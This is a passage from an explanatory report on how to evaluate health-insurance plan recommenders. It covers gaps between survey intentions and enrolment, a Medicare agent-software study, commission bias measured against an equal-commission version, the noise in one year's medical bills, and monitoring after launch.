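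| | Terms only | Terms and video | Terms, video and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the high-deductible plan would probably cost them less | 41.1% | 50.1% | 63.0% |
| Intended to choose it | 40.7% | 42.1% | 46.5% |
| Enrolled in it | 41% | 43% | 43% |

The increase in enrolment was small enough to be due to chance, but an evaluator who looked only at the survey would have reported a success. Some employees wrote that they were nervous about leaving a plan they knew, or did not want to manage the savings account that came with the cheaper one.

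Employees who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency responded differently. In this group, 32% of those who saw only the terms intended to choose the high-deductible plan, compared with 25% of those who also saw the video and 29% of those who got the charts as well. Their caution may have been sensible, because the savings arrive month by month and a large bill can come in January. A test that looked only for moves to the cheapest plan would have counted it as a failure.

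*From Intent to Inertia* (Gravert, 2024) found an even wider gap between intention and action in a Danish experiment on electricity contracts. One group was offered a broker that would switch them to the cheapest supplier, with the first month free. In that group, 36% planned to switch within three months, compared with 8.5% of the control group. According to smart meter records, 3.85% actually switched, compared with 2.54% of the control group.

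More information doesn't reliably close this gap. In a trial summarised by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, messages to customers of a US insurance exchange increased visits to its website by about 6 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the plans people chose, possibly because the messages did not recommend a particular plan. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested whether clients of a French robo-adviser would follow its advice more often if they saw an explanation. They did not find the expected increase.

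Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran a ten-week investment experiment and found that people did significantly better when the software carried out its recommendations by default than when it only gave advice. But a default also makes a bad recommender more harmful, because more of its advice is carried out. People also have to agree to such a service first. *Encouraging consumer activity through automatic switching of the electricity contract* reports a field experiment with about 2,600 customers of a German switching service, in which arguments meant to increase its use could have no effect or even put people off.

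A high acceptance rate isn't evidence that the advice is good. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that involving a human helped largely because it made the AI's advice more emotionally appealing.

### Software for insurance agents

The private Medicare marketplace that Gruber and colleagues studied gave its recommender to agents instead of customers. The marketplace served retirees from large employers and assigned them to agents at random. Agents' bonuses did not depend on which Medicare Advantage plan a customer chose. Few agents used the software in 2015. By 2017, the marketplace had built it into their enrolment screens and required them to request its recommendations for every customer.

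Customers were randomly assigned to agents, but the software was not randomly assigned, so the main comparison is between 2015 and 2017. Customers' plans cost them an average of $1,261 more than the cheapest available plan in 2015 and $895 more in 2017. Part of that improvement came from changes in the plans on offer. To account for those changes, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave each plan feature in 2015 and applied those weights to the 2017 plans. They estimated that customers choosing this way would have paid an average of $1,173 more than the cheapest plan in 2017, so they put the effect of the software at $278 per customer.

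In 2015, choices were about 6.5 times as sensitive to a dollar of premium as to a dollar of expected out-of-pocket costs. By 2017, they were about equally sensitive to both. The share of customers whose plan was within $500 of the cheapest rose from 24% to 47%. Most of the benefit went to customers of the weaker agents. On average, customers of the worst fifth of agents gained $354, while customers of the best fifth lost $55. The average call became 11 minutes shorter.

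The costs in these figures are the software's own predictions, so the researchers also looked for evidence that did not depend on them. The following year, 3.2% of people in their top-scoring plan changed plans, compared with 8.4% of people in plans that scored below 75. People who reject a recommendation may differ from those who accept it, so the researchers also compared customers who had been randomly assigned to different agents. Customers whose agents tended to choose higher-scoring plans were less likely to change plans.

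This supports the claim that the software helped, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The researchers report that a 3-point rise in an agent's average score made customers 7 percentage points less likely to switch, a drop almost as large as the share of all customers who switched.

Good advice can also change the market in ways that would not be visible in a small trial. Once agents had the software, healthier customers were more likely to choose less generous plans and sicker customers more generous ones. Across a whole market, this sorting could raise premiums for generous plans. Gruber and colleagues did not estimate this effect. Medicare's higher payments for sicker members help to limit it.

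### Choosing what to compare the recommender with

People's unaided choices are a low standard for judging a recommender. NBER's *Spousal Following and Medicare Part D Plan Choice* reports that 73% of married people with a Medicare drug plan choose the same plan as their spouse, although the best plan depends on each person's own prescriptions. A recommender could easily improve on such choices while still favouring plans that pay high commissions.

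Suppose three groups of users choose from the invented menu of three plans, and each user has a 20% chance of being ill during the year. The first group has no recommender. The second has a recommender that takes commissions into account, and the third has the same recommender with all commissions set equal.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 50% | 20% | 30% | $202 |
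| Recommender with commission weight | 10% | 60% | 30% | $146 |
| Same recommender, equal commissions | 10% | 85% | 5% | $36 |

The operator could truthfully advertise that its recommender saves users $56 a year compared with not using one. But the same software would save them $110 a year more if commission didn't influence its recommendations. An evaluator should report both figures so that users know whether the recommender helps them and how much the commission's influence costs them.

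Only someone with inside access can find the $110, because it requires running the version with equal commissions and assigning real users to it. An outside evaluator can instead offer the third group a public tool that earns no commission, but that tool will also differ from the recommender in other ways.

Comparing users' plans with the best available plan measures how much better they could have done, not whether the advice made them better off. Even with the software's help, customers in the Medicare marketplace were $895 worse off on average than they would have been in the best available plan. This shortfall does not measure bias, because the agents had no financial reason to prefer one Medicare Advantage plan to another.

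### Why one year's bills can mislead

An operator might try to measure whether the advice helped by adding up what users paid over the following year. A user who follows good advice to move from Plan A to Plan B will pay $500 more that year if they stay healthy and $2,700 less if they fall ill. For a group of such users, the move lowers the total bill only if more than about 15.6% of them fall ill.

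If each user has a 20% chance of falling ill, usually enough of them will fall ill for the good advice to show a saving. But in a group of 10 users, there is a 38% chance that too few will, and the advice will appear to have cost them money. The chance is about 13% with 100 users and well under 1% with 1,000.

These figures assume that the evaluator prices both plans for the same people. Comparing the bills of two separate groups adds random variation, because one group may happen to be healthier. With 400 users on each plan, about the size of the groups in the drug plan trial, the standard error of the difference is about $117. A trial of that size would probably not detect the true difference of $140.

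A larger sample doesn't average out luck that affects everybody. If a mild winter cut the chance of an ill year from 20% to 15%, Plan B would cost an average of $20 more than Plan A, no matter how many users the evaluator counted.

Much of the variation in medical costs is hard to predict. The version of the software used in the Medicare marketplace explained only about 7% of the variation in medical spending between people, and a version that also asked about past visits and hospital stays explained about 10%. Both figures were respectable for the field.

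The main measure should therefore be expected cost, or a version adjusted for risk. Later bills can be used to check the predictions. If the software gave each of 1,000 users a 20% chance of a year of illness and 260 had one instead of the expected 200, the gap is more than four standard errors, too large to be explained by individual luck. The evaluator should then check whether similar people who didn't use the recommender were also ill more often than expected. If they weren't, the software's estimates of risk are probably too low.

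### Monitoring after launch

A recommender that passes its first trial can get worse, so the operator should keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on a version with equal commissions and continue comparing the plans they choose with those other users choose. The operator should also save the menu, the recommendation and the user's answers from the day of each choice, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably a year later.

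Complaints are the first evidence the operator gets of how people fared after following the advice. The operator should count them per 1,000 enrolments and sort them by cause, since a doctor missing from the plan's network needs a different fix from a rude agent. The rate may rise only because complaining has become easier, and it may be low because users haven't noticed they are overpaying.

Early plan changes are another sign of whether users are better off. The operator should separate users who chose to leave from those whose plan closed, and find out whether a broker prompted the move, because some brokers earn money from switches. A low rate of changes is weak evidence that users are satisfied. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied people on low incomes whom Medicare had moved to randomly chosen drug plans. Some were placed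 in plans that covered few of the drugs they took. Everyone in the study could leave in any month, but people in the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than those in the best-fitting ones. Fewer than 10% ever opted out of their assigned plan.

After a year, the evaluator can recalculate regret by applying the rules of every plan on the original menu to the care each user received. Luck and forgone care both affect this figure. In the study by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, people assigned to one of their worst-fitting plans cut their drug use by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for people in better-fitting plans. The reductions were pronounced for valuable drugs that treat chronic conditions. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with the prescriptions each user had before joining the plan, and look for treatments that stopped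 soon after the user joined.

The evaluator needs to report results for sick and disabled users separately, but there may be too few of them for a reliable average. If 5% of 2,000 users have a disability, the evaluator has only 100 people to study, and a few very large bills can largely determine their average. Following more of these users, or combining several years of data, makes the average more reliable. The evaluator must also count people who gave up before they got a recommendation or whom the phone system turned away, because otherwise a recommender's results could improve when the users who are hardest to serve drop out.

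The operator should repeat the whole evaluation after any change in commissions or software. Comparing results before and after the change can mislead if the menu of plans changed at the same time. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can run the old software on the new menu, or give the new version to a random half of users first. The evaluation is also worth repeating every enrolment season, even if the operator has changed nothing, because insurers may have redesigned their plans to score well, as Gruber and colleagues warn.
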